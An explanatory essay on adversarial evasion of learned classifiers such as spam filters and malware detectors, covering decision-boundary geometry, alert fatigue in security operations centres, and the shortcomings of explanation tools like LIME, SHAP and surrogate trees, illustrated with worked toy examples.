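# Evasion of learned classifiers and the interpretability of their decision boundaries

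## What is a decision boundary, and what counts as evading it?

A learned classifier is a program that assigns inputs to classes using a formula fitted to labelled examples. Security teams use classifiers to sort files, messages and network events into harmless and harmful. *Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (McDaniel, Papernot and Celik, 2016) described machine learning as the basis of almost all detection that does not rely on signatures, the fixed patterns that older tools use to recognise known threats. A classifier's decision boundary is the line at which its output changes from one class to another. Evasion means changing a harmful input so that it falls on the harmless side of that line but still does its harm. The boundary is hard to inspect, yet attackers have still got harmful inputs across it. Both problems belong to adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on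 learned models and defences against them.

### From a mail to a verdict

A classifier works on numbers that software extracts from an email or a program. Each number records one of a fixed set of properties, called features. For email, McDaniel and colleagues list keywords, the sender's and recipient's domains, and embedded content as typical features. The model combines the numbers into a score, and comparing that score with a threshold determines how the input is classified.

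Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) formalize this in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. A feature mapping φ turns an object z, such as an email, into a list of n numbers, x = φ(z). A second function gives x a score for each class, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score. With only two classes, the classifier can simply compare the difference between the two scores to a single threshold.

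A toy mail filter makes this concrete. It has five features, each equal to 1 if a certain word occurs in the mail and 0 if it does not:

score = 2.0 × prize + 1.6 × award + 1.5 × urgent − 1.0 × meeting − 0.8 × regards

The filter flags any email that scores above 2.5. An email with "prize" and "urgent" scores 3.5, so the filter flags it. If the sender adds "meeting" and "regards", the score drops to 1.7 and the email passes, although its offer of a prize has not changed.

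A program sets these weights during training. It starts with a model that holds no information, then goes through the labelled mails and raises or lowers the words' weights to fit them. A word ends up with a negative weight if it appears mostly in harmless mail, as "meeting" and "regards" plausibly would in an office.

The decision boundary of the toy filter is the set of points at which the score is exactly 2.5. With two features it would be a straight line, and with five it is a flat surface in five dimensions. Since every word is either present or absent, only 32 kinds of mail exist for this filter, and it flags 10 of them. One kind, mail with "prize", "urgent" and "meeting", lies on the boundary and passes because its score of 2.5 is not above the threshold. A neural network, which feeds its inputs through layers of small calculations, can instead have a boundary that bends almost anywhere.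 A random forest, which pools the votes of many decision trees, has a boundary made of steps.

The true division between scams and honest mail is also a boundary, though no program computes it. McDaniel and colleagues distinguish this real decision boundary from the model's approximation of it, and they locate the opportunity for evasion where the two differ. Even a well-built model can have such gaps. A classifier can get every training example right and still go wrong in regions where it had no examples, and training data almost never cover the whole feature space. Accuracy on ordinary mail is therefore weak evidence of security, because it measures average performance and an attacker looks for the worst case.

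### The same mails under a written rule

The older way to build a detector is to write a rule by hand. A written rule states an explicit condition and raises an alert when an input matches it. For the toy mails, a written rule might flag any mail that contains both "prize" and "urgent".

| Words in the mail | Score | Learned filter | Written rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| prize, urgent | 3.5 | flags | flags |
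| prize, urgent, meeting, regards | 1.7 | passes | flags |
| award, urgent | 3.1 | flags | passes |

The rule catches the padded scam that gets past the filter, because adding words cannot undo a match. But it misses the mail that offers an "award", which the filter flags by a wide margin. Of the 32 possible kinds of mail, the rule flags 8 and the filter flags 10, but only 6 are flagged by both.

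The two detectors fail in different ways. The filter weighs everything together, so it can catch wording its makers never thought of, but enough innocent material can outweigh a suspicious word. The rule depends only on two words, so padding doesn't affect it, but using a synonym evades it. A rule also has a decision boundary, since some inputs match and others do not, and attackers can evade it. Unlike the filter's boundary, the rule's boundary is written out in the rule itself.

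### What counts as evasion

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an adversarial example in its March 2025 edition as a modified input that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). Evasion is the attack that produces such inputs. NIST released a draft of the next edition on November 9, 2026, and is accepting comments until December 18. The draft still classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. According to NIST (2026), it focuses on attacks against agentic systems, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Until the draft is final, the 2025 edition is the firmer reference for older targets such as mail filters and malware detectors.

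In security, evasion requires that someone altered the input and that the harm survived the alteration. *REPLICANT* (2026), a paper on malware detectors, describes it as modifying malicious programs so that a detector classes them as harmless "while retaining their original behavior". A scammer who deletes the fraudulent offer from an email will get it delivered, but this isn't evasion because the email is no longer harmful. A scam that passes because the filter never learned that kind of wording is an ordinary miss, since no one altered it to get past the filter. Researchers demonstrated evasion of linear spam filters, like the one in the toy example, as early as 2004.

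Poisoning comes earlier than evasion. The attacker corrupts the training data or the model's parameters, and the damage shows once the model is in use. Suppose a scammer slipped many prize offers into the training set under the label "harmless", and the weight of "prize" came out at 0.8 instead of 2.0. The plain "prize, urgent" mail would then score 2.3 and pass unchanged. Poisoning moves the boundary itself, rather than moving an input across it as evasion does. Vassilev and colleagues class both as violations of integrity, because both make the system produce the predictions an adversary wants.

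How hard it is to evade a classifier depends a good deal on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data and the design of the model. For the toy filter, this means having the table of weights and the threshold, so the attacker can work out an evasion by subtraction. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the internals and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. Some systems return a score and others only a verdict. A score is more informative because it shows whether a change helped before the verdict flips. Vassilev and colleagues also recognise gray-box attacks, in which the attacker has partial knowledge, for instance of which features the model uses but not of its parameters. They regard black-box attacks as the most practical kind, and their main reason for studying white-box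 attacks is to test systems and defences against the worst case. A high success rate in a white-box experiment is therefore evidence of how weak a model is, but only indirect evidence of what outsiders achieve.

### Numbers and real objects

The literature also distinguishes throughout between feature space, which contains the numbers the classifier works on, and problem space, which contains the actual emails, programs and network connections. An attack in feature space alters the numbers directly. It looks for a change δ such that the classifier gives x + δ the verdict the attacker wants. For the padded scam, δ has a 1 in the positions for "meeting" and "regards", which lowers the score by 1.8.

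In the toy example, this gap is easy to close because anyone can type two words, but closing it is not easy with software. Pierazzi and colleagues explain that the feature mapping usually has no inverse. Many different programs can share one list of features, and some lists match no working program. An attacker also cannot simply follow the slope of the score back to the file, as is possible with images, because the mapping from file to features is not smooth. *REPLICANT* gives the example of Android malware, where most features record whether something is present. Changing a 0 to a 1 means adding the corresponding code or permission to the app, while changing a 1 to a 0 may mean removing a part that the malware needs.

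Pierazzi and colleagues set out four conditions that a changed object has to satisfy:

- The attacker must have some way of making the change, and in some settings can add material but not remove it.
- The object must keep its meaning or function. No general procedure can decide whether two programs do the same thing, so researchers check this with tests.
- It must look plausible to a person who inspects it.
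- It must survive processing that has nothing to do with machine learning, such as a tool that strips unused code.

They also point out that changing a real object tends to alter unintended features, which they call side-effect features.

These conditions help in checking published results. An experiment that edits only the feature list shows that the boundary is close by, but not whether any real file can reach it. Pierazzi and colleagues counted more than 1,600 papers on adversarial machine learning from the six years before their paper. Roughly 40 dealt with malware, and many of those worked only in feature space.

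### Why not flag more?

The padded scam scores 1.7, so a threshold of 1.5 would catch it. But that threshold would also flag any mail that mentions a prize and none of the other four words, such as a school's message about its prize-giving. It would flag 17 of the 32 kinds of mail, up from 10. A harmless input that a detector flags is a false positive, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the detector flags.

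In security, even a low false positive rate can make most alerts false, because attacks are rare. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) traces this point to Stefan Axelsson's work on the base-rate fallacy. If 100 of a million daily events are malicious, a detector that catches 99% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest produces 99 correct alerts and 9,999 false ones, so about one alert in a hundred is real. For half of the alerts to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to roughly 0.01%.

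The best threshold then depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose the score is a well-founded probability p that an input is harmful, a miss causes a loss of M, and a false positive causes a loss of F. The expected loss is p × M for passing the input and (1 − p) × F for flagging it, so flagging is better whenever p is above F / (F + M). If a miss is 999 times as bad as a false positive, the detector should flag anything with more than one chance in a thousand of being harmful. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) makes the same general point, that missed attacks and needless investigations are not equally harmful. The formula leaves out the time people need to read the alerts. Once there are more alerts than they have time to read, each further false positive takes attention from something else, so F rises and the threshold has to rise with it.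 A higher threshold gives an evader more room. At a threshold of 2.5, the padded scam passes because its score is 0.8 too low to be flagged.

Written rules face the same trade-off. Shortening the toy rule to "urgent" alone would catch the award scam, but it would also flag any colleague's message containing that word. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of network detection rules, reports that rules matching a generalised characteristic, which practitioners believe widens coverage, significantly increase analysts' workload.

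### The people who receive the alerts

The people who read these alerts work in a security operations centre, which monitors an organisation's computers and networks, often around the clock. Such teams typically have two to ten members, according to *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026). Their software gathers records from firewalls, routers and other sources on one platform, and documents called playbooks set out how to respond. Tier 1 analysts, who are usually junior, assess each alert first. Tier 2 analysts investigate incidents, and Tier 3 analysts do forensic work and look for threats that no alert has revealed.

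Such centres seldom let outsiders measure their workload. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, studies one of them, the nine-person team at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. Its network monitoring tool raised more than 115 million alerts between 2018 and 2022, or 24,000 to 134,000 a day. About 0.01% were connected with a true attack, meaning one that succeeded. At least 27% came from attacks that failed. Another 49% were what analysts call benign triggers, meaning that the detector matched what it was supposed to match but the activity had a legitimate explanation, such as an outdated program that the organisation keeps on purpose. Even with this many alerts, 4 of the 11 true attacks in the period could not be detected from them. The centre runs an unusually open research network, and these alerts came from written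 rules, so the figures describe the setting in which a learned classifier would be used more than the classifier's own error rate.

Benign triggers may also explain why 18 members of such centres, in an earlier interview study that Yang and colleagues recount, complained about the volume of alerts but were not concerned about false positives. Later interviews suggested that analysts see most so-called false positives as benign triggers, where the tool has made no mistake, but a harmless input takes up someone's time either way.

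Ndichu and colleagues list ways that analysts cope with too many alerts, including suppressing whole categories of alert, skimming by severity and relying too heavily on the tool's own severity score. The rarity of real alarms also affects judgment. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes an earlier experiment in which some participants trained on simulated alarms of which 52% were real, and others on a set of which 12% were real. When both groups then judged alarms of which 32% were real, those who had trained on the set with more real alarms caught more threats and mistook fewer false alarms for real ones.

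Analysts must also be able to explain why they closed or escalated an alert, especially to customers when the decision was wrong. Moosmann and colleagues tested this with 12 full-time analysts at a European centre, who judged six cases drawn from their own systems and explained each decision in writing. The analysts correctly judged whether the alarm was real about 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations identified the actual cause. Neither expertise nor self-confidence predicted who would explain well. Six cases at a single centre are too few to show how common this is, but some of these analysts reported that information was missing even though they had all the necessary tools.

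## Why can an analyst not read the boundary as one reads a rule?

An analyst who wants to know why a written rule raised an alert can open the rule and read its condition. A very small classifier allows the same. The toy mail filter, with its five words and its threshold of 2.5, flags exactly the mails that contain:

- "prize", "award" and "urgent";
- "prize" and "award", unless "meeting" and "regards" are both there too;
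- "prize" and "urgent", unless "meeting" is there too;
- "award" and "urgent", unless "meeting" or "regards" is there too.

Anyone can check these four clauses against the weights, and an analyst who thinks one is wrong can dispute it. No one can rewrite a working malware detector this way, first of all because of its inputs.

### Features that mean nothing to a person

*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) is a public dataset of more than 3.2 million files for training and testing malware detectors. It describes each Windows program by 2,568 numbers. A person can interpret some of them, such as the file's size or the number of certificates in its digital signature, but not others, such as the 256 that form a byte histogram. A file is a sequence of bytes, each with a value from 0 to 255, and the histogram records how often each value occurs. The value 72 may be a capital H in a text,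 part of an instruction or the shade of a pixel, and the histogram counts all of these together. An earlier dataset, *EMBER* (2018), converts the counts into shares of the whole file, so one share can rise only if others fall. It therefore makes little sense to ask what a single entry does on its own.

Function names cause a different difficulty. Programs list the functions they use from system libraries, and there are too many possible names to give each its own feature. *EMBER* therefore uses feature hashing, in which a fixed formula assigns each name to one of a limited number of bins and the model receives only the bins. If 10,000 names go into 1,000 bins, ten unrelated names share a bin on average. If training gives one bin a large weight, an analyst with all the training files can list the names in that bin, but they all share the same weight. A name that no one has used before also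 gets the weight of the bin it falls into.

### Small weights in large numbers

Readable features would not be enough to make the boundary readable as a rule. Suppose a filter flags any mail that contains at least 11 of 21 suspicious words, all weighted equally. Written out in clauses like the four above, the filter needs one clause for every set of 11 words, or 352,716 clauses. An analyst can still sum it up as "most of these words". With unequal weights, even that summary fails, because a few heavy words can count as much as many light ones.

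Single verdicts are also hard to explain. If a mail contains 14 of the 21 words, the filter would still flag it after the sender removed any three, so the alert does not depend on any one word. Feature attribution tools assign each word a share of the credit, but this does not give the analyst a condition that the mail did or did not meet.

### A boundary made of flat pieces

In a linear filter, a word moves the score by the same amount in every mail. This stops being true in a neural network. Many networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU adds up its inputs with weights, outputs zero if the sum is below a cutoff, and otherwise outputs the excess. Consider a network that receives only the number of links in a mail, x, and the number of prices it quotes, y, and has three such units:

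h₁ = max(0, x − 1)

h₂ = max(0, y − 1)

h₃ = max(0, x + y − 6)

score = h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃

Suppose a network flags mails that score above 3. Going from three links to five raises the score from 2 to 4 in a mail with no prices, so the network flags it, but lowers the score from 4 to 2 in a mail with three prices, so the network passes it. Whether links are suspicious therefore depends on the prices. Training could lead to this behavior if the harmless mail included many shopping newsletters, which are full of both. Among 2,568 features, almost 3.3 million pairs might interact like this, and larger groups can interact too.

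Each unit is either on or off, and the lines at which the three units switch cut the plane into seven regions. Within any one region the score is an ordinary linear formula, so the boundary there is straight:

| Region | Score | Boundary |
|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 1, y ≤ 1 | 0 | none |
| x ≤ 1, y > 1, x + y ≤ 6 | y − 1 | y = 4 |
| x > 1, y > 1, x + y ≤ 6 | x + y − 2 | x + y = 5 |
| x > 1, y ≤ 1, x + y ≤ 6 | x − 1 | x = 4 |
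| x ≤ 1, y > 1, x + y > 6 | 11 − 2x − y | 2x + y = 8 |
| x > 1, y > 1, x + y > 6 | 10 − x − y | x + y = 7 |
| x > 1, y ≤ 1, x + y > 6 | 11 − x − 2y | x + 2y = 8 |

Three units produce a boundary of six pieces, which form two bent lines. The network flags the emails that fall between these lines.

*The Geometry of Deep Networks* (Balestriero, Cosentino and colleagues, 2019) derives the general form. In each region r, the boundary is the set of points where ⟨α_r, x⟩ + β_r = 0, with weights α_r and an offset β_r that depend on which units are on. With many features, the pieces are flat facets instead of lines. Where the facets of regions r and s meet, the angle θ between them satisfies cos θ = |⟨α_r, α_s⟩| / (‖α_r‖ ‖α_s‖). In the toy network, the lines y = 4 and x + y = 5 meet at 45 degrees.

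So a formula for the boundary exists, and for any one input a computer can find the facet that matters. Balestriero and colleagues also give two reasons why this helps an analyst less than it seems to. First, the facets depend on each other. If someone raised the cutoff in h₃ from 6 to 7 to correct a mistake about newsletters, three of the six pieces would move. In general, no one can change a single region of a network without affecting others, the way one can add an exception to a single clause of a written rule. Second, in their experiments with image classifiers of standard size, they never found more than one image from the dataset in the same region. An analyst could read the linear formula behind one verdict, but it would apply to no other image in the dataset.

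### How many pieces there are

Since each unit is on or off, a network with N ReLUs has at most 2^N regions. Whether it can have anywhere near that many depends on its depth, the number of layers of units. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) showed that stacking layers can produce exponentially many regions. *A Lower Bound for the Number of Linear Regions* (2025) restates the result for a network with n₀ inputs and L layers of n units each. Some choice of weights gives at least p^(n₀(L − 1)) regions, where p is n / n₀ rounded down.

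For two inputs and three hidden layers of 32 units, with the output as the fourth layer, this comes to 16⁶, or nearly 17 million. Adding another hidden layer of 32 units multiplies the figure by 256. Doubling the width of the three existing layers instead adds three times as many units but multiplies the figure by only 64.

Actual networks have far fewer regions. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) proved in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* that in a network with random starting weights, the average number of regions along a straight line grows only in proportion to the number of units. When they trained networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the count stayed close to the number of units throughout training. The extreme cases are fragile. A network with 3n + 4 units can produce a sawtooth function with 2^n teeth, but slight random changes to its weights destroy most of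 the structure.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity Saturation*, counted regions exactly in small networks. One network, with two inputs and three hidden layers of 32 units, had about 1,150 regions before training and about 4,200 after training on 500 random points with random labels, while the theory allows nearly 17 million. Depth also adds fewer regions than the theory allows. *The Geometry of ReLU Networks through the ReLU Transition Graph* (2025) estimated about 4,400 regions at depth 2 and 7,060 at depth 4, for layers of 128 units, while the upper bound rose from 66 million to more than 4 × 10¹⁵.

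These counts do not show that a malware detector is readable, because they come from lines or from spaces with very few dimensions. When Qi and colleagues gave the same three layers a third input, the count before training rose from about 1,150 to about 12,650. For a network with N units and n₀ inputs, the survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) gives a bound on the expected count that grows like N^n₀ / n₀! when units outnumber inputs and is of the order of 2^N otherwise. With 1,000 units and 2,568 inputs, the bound is of the order of 2^1,000, so low counts on lines and in the plane are compatible with an enormous total.

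A small number of regions does not show that a network has learned a clear rule either. With 10,000 random points instead of 500, the network of Qi and colleagues ended with about 41 regions and failed to form a useful boundary. This is an extreme case, because random labels contain no pattern to learn.

### One tree and five hundred trees

Decision trees do not use weighted sums. A tree applies one test after another, such as whether the file is larger than a certain size, until it reaches a leaf with a verdict. The path to the leaf amounts to a written rule. A balanced tree with 64 leaves reaches any verdict after six tests, all of which an analyst can read.

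Accurate detectors use many trees. The benchmark model in *EMBER2024* has 500 trees with 64 leaves each, built by boosting, which means that each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Every tree contributes a small amount to the score, and the boundary lies wherever the 500 contributions add up to the threshold. An analyst can still read each tree, but not the sum, which depends on 31,500 tests across the model. If the trees were balanced, a single verdict would depend on 3,000 of those tests, none of them decisive.

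*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) examines this using computational complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Under the standard assumption that P ≠ NP, no efficient method can compute explanations for all ensembles, even when every member is tiny. Limiting an ensemble to a few members means it can be explained efficiently if they are decision trees, but not if they are linear models. These are worst-case results, so a particular forest may still be easy to explain. They also cover only what a computer can work out, and a person may not be able to follow an explanation that a computer finds quickly.

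### Why a flat picture misleads

With two features, an analyst can draw the boundary instead. *DeepView* (2019), which presents a method for visualising classifiers, describes this simple case, in which one applies the classifier at every position around the data and colours the background by the predicted class. The toy network's six pieces would show up at once. A grid of 100 by 100 takes 10,000 evaluations. For n features it takes 100^n, as Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) point out in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, so ten features would take 10²⁰.

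Most pictures therefore project the data onto a plane, where different inputs land on the same spot. A plot of the toy mail filter using only "prize" and "urgent" would put eight kinds of mail in the corner where both words occur. The filter flags six of them and passes two, so no line on that plot could be its boundary. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) note in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* that projections also distort distances, and that the original point can't be recovered from its place in the picture.

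Flat pictures of high-dimensional data unavoidably distort distances. Burfitt and colleagues explain that in spaces with many dimensions, most randomly chosen points lie at similar distances from each other. On a plane, at most three points can all be equally far apart, so a flat picture of a thousand such points has to place some close together and others far apart. *High-Dimensional Data Classification in Concentric Coordinates* (2025) shows the effect on 60,000 MNIST digits plotted with t-SNE, a popular projection method. The digits form tidy clusters, but the plot misrepresents the borders between classes and wrongly puts outliers inside clusters. An analyst could mistake a gap between two clusters for a safe margin.

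A slice is more accurate than a projection. It holds all but two directions fixed and shows the classifier's actual outputs on that plane, with correct distances. But it covers only one of countless planes, and the boundary may look quite different on another.

### What researchers can measure instead

Researchers can measure some properties of a boundary without plotting it, such as its distance from an input or how much it bends. They have mostly done so for image classifiers, where every point in the input space is an image of some kind. In malware detection, many points correspond to no working program, so the figures below do not carry over directly.

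In the toy network, the harmless mails form two areas, one on each side of the flagged band. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, investigated whether each class in a large image classifier forms one connected area or many separate ones. They took pairs of points with the same verdict and searched for a path between them along which the verdict never changed. They tried 1,000 pairs in each of three settings and always found a path, even when one of the points was an image altered so that the network misclassified it. They checked the paths only at sampled points, so this is good evidence that the classes are connected, but not a proof. The areas were not simple in shape, since a blend of two images from one class stayed in the class about 80% of the time, while a blend of five or more usually left it.

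Fawzi and colleagues also measured the boundary's curvature near 1,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes. The boundary was almost flat in most directions and strongly curved in a few. Different images shared the curved directions, but these are patterns of pixels with no everyday names.

The 2017 work left open how the boundary lies in many directions at once. Paiton and colleagues studied this in two networks of different design, using 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images. For each image, they searched for the shortest change that altered the classification, then for the shortest such change at right angles to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions. They also measured the distance to the boundary along 100 random directions in the space between these. The distance grew smoothly and slowly from each searched direction to the next,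 with most of the growth in the first few. It should have jumped if the boundary came close to the image only at a few sharp spikes. Because the search may miss the shortest change, the distances it found are upper bounds.

The training method affected the boundary's distance and curvature much more than the network's design or its accuracy on test images did. Adversarial training, in which a network also learns from altered inputs with their correct labels, moved the boundary further away and made it flatter. Two networks with the same design and similar accuracy can therefore have quite different boundaries, and an analyst cannot tell from the figures that usually accompany a model which kind of boundary it has.

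Burfitt and colleagues measure the size of the boundary. For the toy network this is the total length of the six pieces, about 17.8 units. With more features the boundary becomes a surface far too complicated to add up piece by piece, so they scatter random points and estimate the share that lies within a small distance ε of it. A formula that Hermann Weyl published in 1939 implies that a thin layer around a surface of area A has a volume of about 2εA, so this share is roughly proportional to the area. With 10,000 points, the standard error of the share is at most half a percentage point, regardless of the number of features. The estimate tends to be low because the method misses points near the boundary when its search fails to find it.

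On three image datasets, convolutional networks, which are designed for images, were more accurate when they had smaller decision boundaries. The relation was less stable for other networks. Measuring the boundary can help an engineer choose between models, but it cannot help an analyst interpret an alert. An analyst who knew only that the toy boundary is 17.8 units long could not tell whether the network flags an email with three links and three prices.

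### The semantic gap

Even with a complete map of a detector's boundary, an analyst would know only which inputs it flags, not what to do about one of them. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson called this difficulty the semantic gap in *Outside the Closed World*, their 2010 paper on why machine learning had found so little practical use in detecting network intrusions. They were writing about anomaly detection, in which a model learns what normal traffic looks like and flags anything unusual. The operator still has to know whether the unusual traffic is an attack. That depends partly on the site's own policy, which the traffic does not contain. A university may allow a file-sharing program that a bank forbids, though the program produces the same traffic at both.

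A written rule narrows the gap because its author had a particular threat in mind and can record it next to the condition. The gap remains, as the many benign triggers at the supercomputing centre in Illinois show, but an analyst there could at least start from the rule's purpose. A score of 3.5 gives the analyst no such starting point, and a list of the features behind it would provide one only if those features meant something.

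A classifier trained on labelled attacks is somewhat easier to interpret than an anomaly detector, because it assigns each input to a class. The meaning of that class depends on where the labels came from. Joyce and colleagues label a file malicious if at least five antivirus products with no known ties to each other detect it. They label it harmless if none does in a scan at least 30 days after the file first appeared, and they discard the files in between. A detector trained on these labels learns to predict a vote among antivirus products. That vote usually matches whether a file is actually harmful, but it can change. The dataset includes 6,315 malicious files that no product detected at first, so labels based on the first scan would have marked them harmless.

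More detailed labels can bring the output closer to what an analyst needs. *EMBER2024* has tags for 118 kinds of behaviour, including ransomware, and a classifier can learn to predict them. Only about 733,000 of the 1.6 million malicious files have a behaviour tag, so the classifier has fewer examples to learn from. An analyst given the verdict "ransomware" also still has to find out whether the file ran, on which computers, and whether the data on them can be recovered.

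## What do explanation tools show of the boundary, and what do they miss?

Explanation tools leave a detector unchanged and produce something simpler for people to read. Feature attribution tools explain one verdict at a time, while surrogate models are readable imitations of the detector that cover many inputs. We can work through the attribution methods by hand on the toy network with three units, which flags mails that score above 3. A mail with five links and three prices scores 2, so the network does not flag it.

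### Credit for one verdict

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, needs only the detector's outputs. It makes many altered copies of the input, has the detector score them, and fits a linear formula to the scores. As Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, write it, LIME looks for the linear function g that minimises

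Σᵢ π(x̃ᵢ) × (f(x̃ᵢ) − g(x̃ᵢ))²

Here f is the detector, x̃ᵢ is an altered copy, and π(x̃ᵢ) is a weight that depends on how far the copy is from the original. The coefficients of g are the explanation.

LIME's explanation depends on how it alters the copies. Suppose each copy differs from the original by at most one link and one price. For the mail with five links and three prices, all the copies lie where the network's formula is 10 − x − y, so LIME recovers that formula exactly, with a weight of −1 for each link and each price. The formula describes the facet of the boundary nearest to the mail, and it correctly implies that removing two links would raise the score to 4 and get the mail flagged.

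The same procedure fails for a mail with three links and three prices. This mail scores 4 and lies on a crease where two regions meet, so adding or removing links lowers the score. The best linear fit is therefore flat, and LIME gives links zero weight, although one link more or fewer would change the classification.

Warnecke and colleagues describe a version that sets randomly chosen features to zero instead. The mail with five links and three prices then has only four possible copies. The empty copy scores 0, the copy with only links scores 4, the copy with only prices scores 2, and the copy with both scores 2. If the four copies are weighted equally, links get a credit of +2 and prices get 0.

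SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) borrows a formula from game theory that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a game among cooperating players. The features are the players and the score is the winnings. SHAP adds the features in every possible order and averages the change that each one makes when it joins. For d features, the credit of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

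The sum runs over all sets S of features other than i, and v(S) is the score when only the features in S are known. The first bracket is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

If unknown features count as zero, adding the five links first raises the score from 0 to 4, and adding the three prices then lowers it to 2. Adding the prices first raises the score to 2, and the links then add nothing. SHAP averages over the two orders, so the links get (4 + 0) / 2 = 2 and the prices get (−2 + 2) / 2 = 0. These credits add up to 2, the difference between this mail's score and an empty mail's, as SHAP guarantees. The prices get zero credit because their opposite effects in the two orders cancel out, but they are the reason the mail passes, since it would score 4 without them.

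Integrated gradients need access to the model's internals. A gradient records how fast the score changes as a feature changes. The method moves in a straight line from a baseline input x′, often all zeros, to the actual input x, and adds up the gradients on the way:

rᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Links have no effect for the first fifth of the way from an empty mail to this one. Each additional link then adds one point until three quarters of the way, and subtracts one point after that. The total for the five links is 5 × (0.55 − 0.25) = 1.5, and the same calculation gives 0.5 for prices.

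| Method | Links | Prices | What the numbers describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, with small alterations | −1 | −1 | The nearest facet of the boundary |
| LIME, with features set to zero | +2 | 0 | The average effect of having a feature at all |
| SHAP, against an empty mail | +2 | 0 | The same, averaged over all orders |
| Integrated gradients, from an empty mail | +1.5 | +0.5 | The slope of the score along one line |

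All four rows are correct. The links make this email look more suspicious than an empty one, but removing one link would make it look even more suspicious. An analyst who uses the +2 to predict what would change the verdict will get the direction wrong. None of these results shows the other five pieces of the boundary.

### A readable imitation of the whole detector

A surrogate tree covers more of the boundary. In 2022, Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, in *AI/ML for Network Security*, presented TRUSTEE, a program that builds such a tree for any detector it can query. With the settings they suggest as a starting point, it works as follows:

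1. The detector classifies the training data, and its verdicts replace the true labels.
2. TRUSTEE draws a random 30% of the data and trains a decision tree on part of it.
3. It finds inputs in the remaining part on which the tree and the detector disagree, and adds them to the data again with the detector's verdicts, so that later trees see more of them.
4. After 50 rounds, it keeps the tree with the highest fidelity, meaning the closest agreement with the detector. It then prunes this tree to the ten branches that handle the most inputs.
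5. It repeats all of this ten times and returns the tree that agrees best with the other nine.

The pruning matters because a faithful tree can be as hard to read as the detector. The unpruned tree for a random forest that recognised network attacks had 899 nodes. Jacobs and colleagues cut it to three branches so they could interpret it, and accepted some loss of fidelity.

Each test in such a tree uses a single feature, so the tree can only approximate a slanted facet, such as x + y = 7 in the toy network, with a staircase. Fidelity measures how often the tree and the detector agree on the available data, so they can disagree where data are sparse without affecting the score. An evader's altered files are likely to lie in those regions.

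### The trouble with missing features

SHAP has to score a file when only some of its features are known, but a detector needs all of them. Interventional SHAP fills the gaps with values from other files. Conditional SHAP takes the average score of files that share the known values. Mohseni, Raff and Gaur showed in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (September 2026) that both can mislead an analyst who reads them as an account of malicious behaviour.

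Interventional SHAP may combine the headers of one program with the byte counts and text strings of another, although in a real program these all come from the same file. Mohseni and colleagues prove that whenever such groups of features depend on each other, the mixed files follow a different distribution from real ones. The detector then has to score combinations unlike any training file. The proof does not establish how much this changes the credit SHAP assigns to each feature, which depends on how the detector behaves on those combinations.

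Dependence between features is easy to find in malware data. In *EMBER* and BODMAS, two public malware datasets, byte counts, text strings and measures of randomness are correlated. In *EMBER2024*, the strongest links are between headers, digital signatures and lists of imported functions. Part of the information in these features comes only from their combination, and replacing one of them with values from another file destroys that part.

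Conditional SHAP avoids scoring impossible files but gives credit to features that the model never uses. Suppose a model uses one feature, and the data contain m − 1 other features that encode the same property. Any one of the m features is enough to work out the score, so the one added first gets all the credit and the rest get none. Each feature comes first in 1/m of the orders, so each receives 1/m of the credit. If the used feature has a credit of 0.6 on its own, adding five copies of it to the data gives all six features a credit of 0.1, although the model is unchanged and ignores the copies.

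An imperfect copy also receives credit. If a model uses only feature B, and the data contain a related feature R with the value r, then R's credit is

φ_R = ½ × ( average score of files with R = r − average score of all files )

If files with this value score 0.9 on average and the average across all files is 0.5, R gets +0.2. In a second dataset, where files with this value average 0.1 and the overall average is still 0.5, R gets −0.2. The same unused feature in the same file therefore counts as evidence of malice in one dataset and against it in the other. Mohseni and colleagues prove that this reversal is possible but did not look for an example in real data.

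They did test the division of credit, using two kinds of boosted trees trained on *EMBER*. When they paired 20 features with exact copies in a LightGBM model, the originals' combined credit fell from 4.08 to 2.06, a loss of 49.5%, compared with the 50% the formula predicts. But with up to 100 added copies per group of features, the loss levelled off between 40% and 50% instead of growing with the number of copies. In an XGBoost model the loss was erratic, with some groups losing more than 80% of their credit and others briefly gaining. The paper attributes this to the trees using only a few of the copies. But the model in the proof uses none of the copies, so the experiment supports the general effect better than the exact formula.

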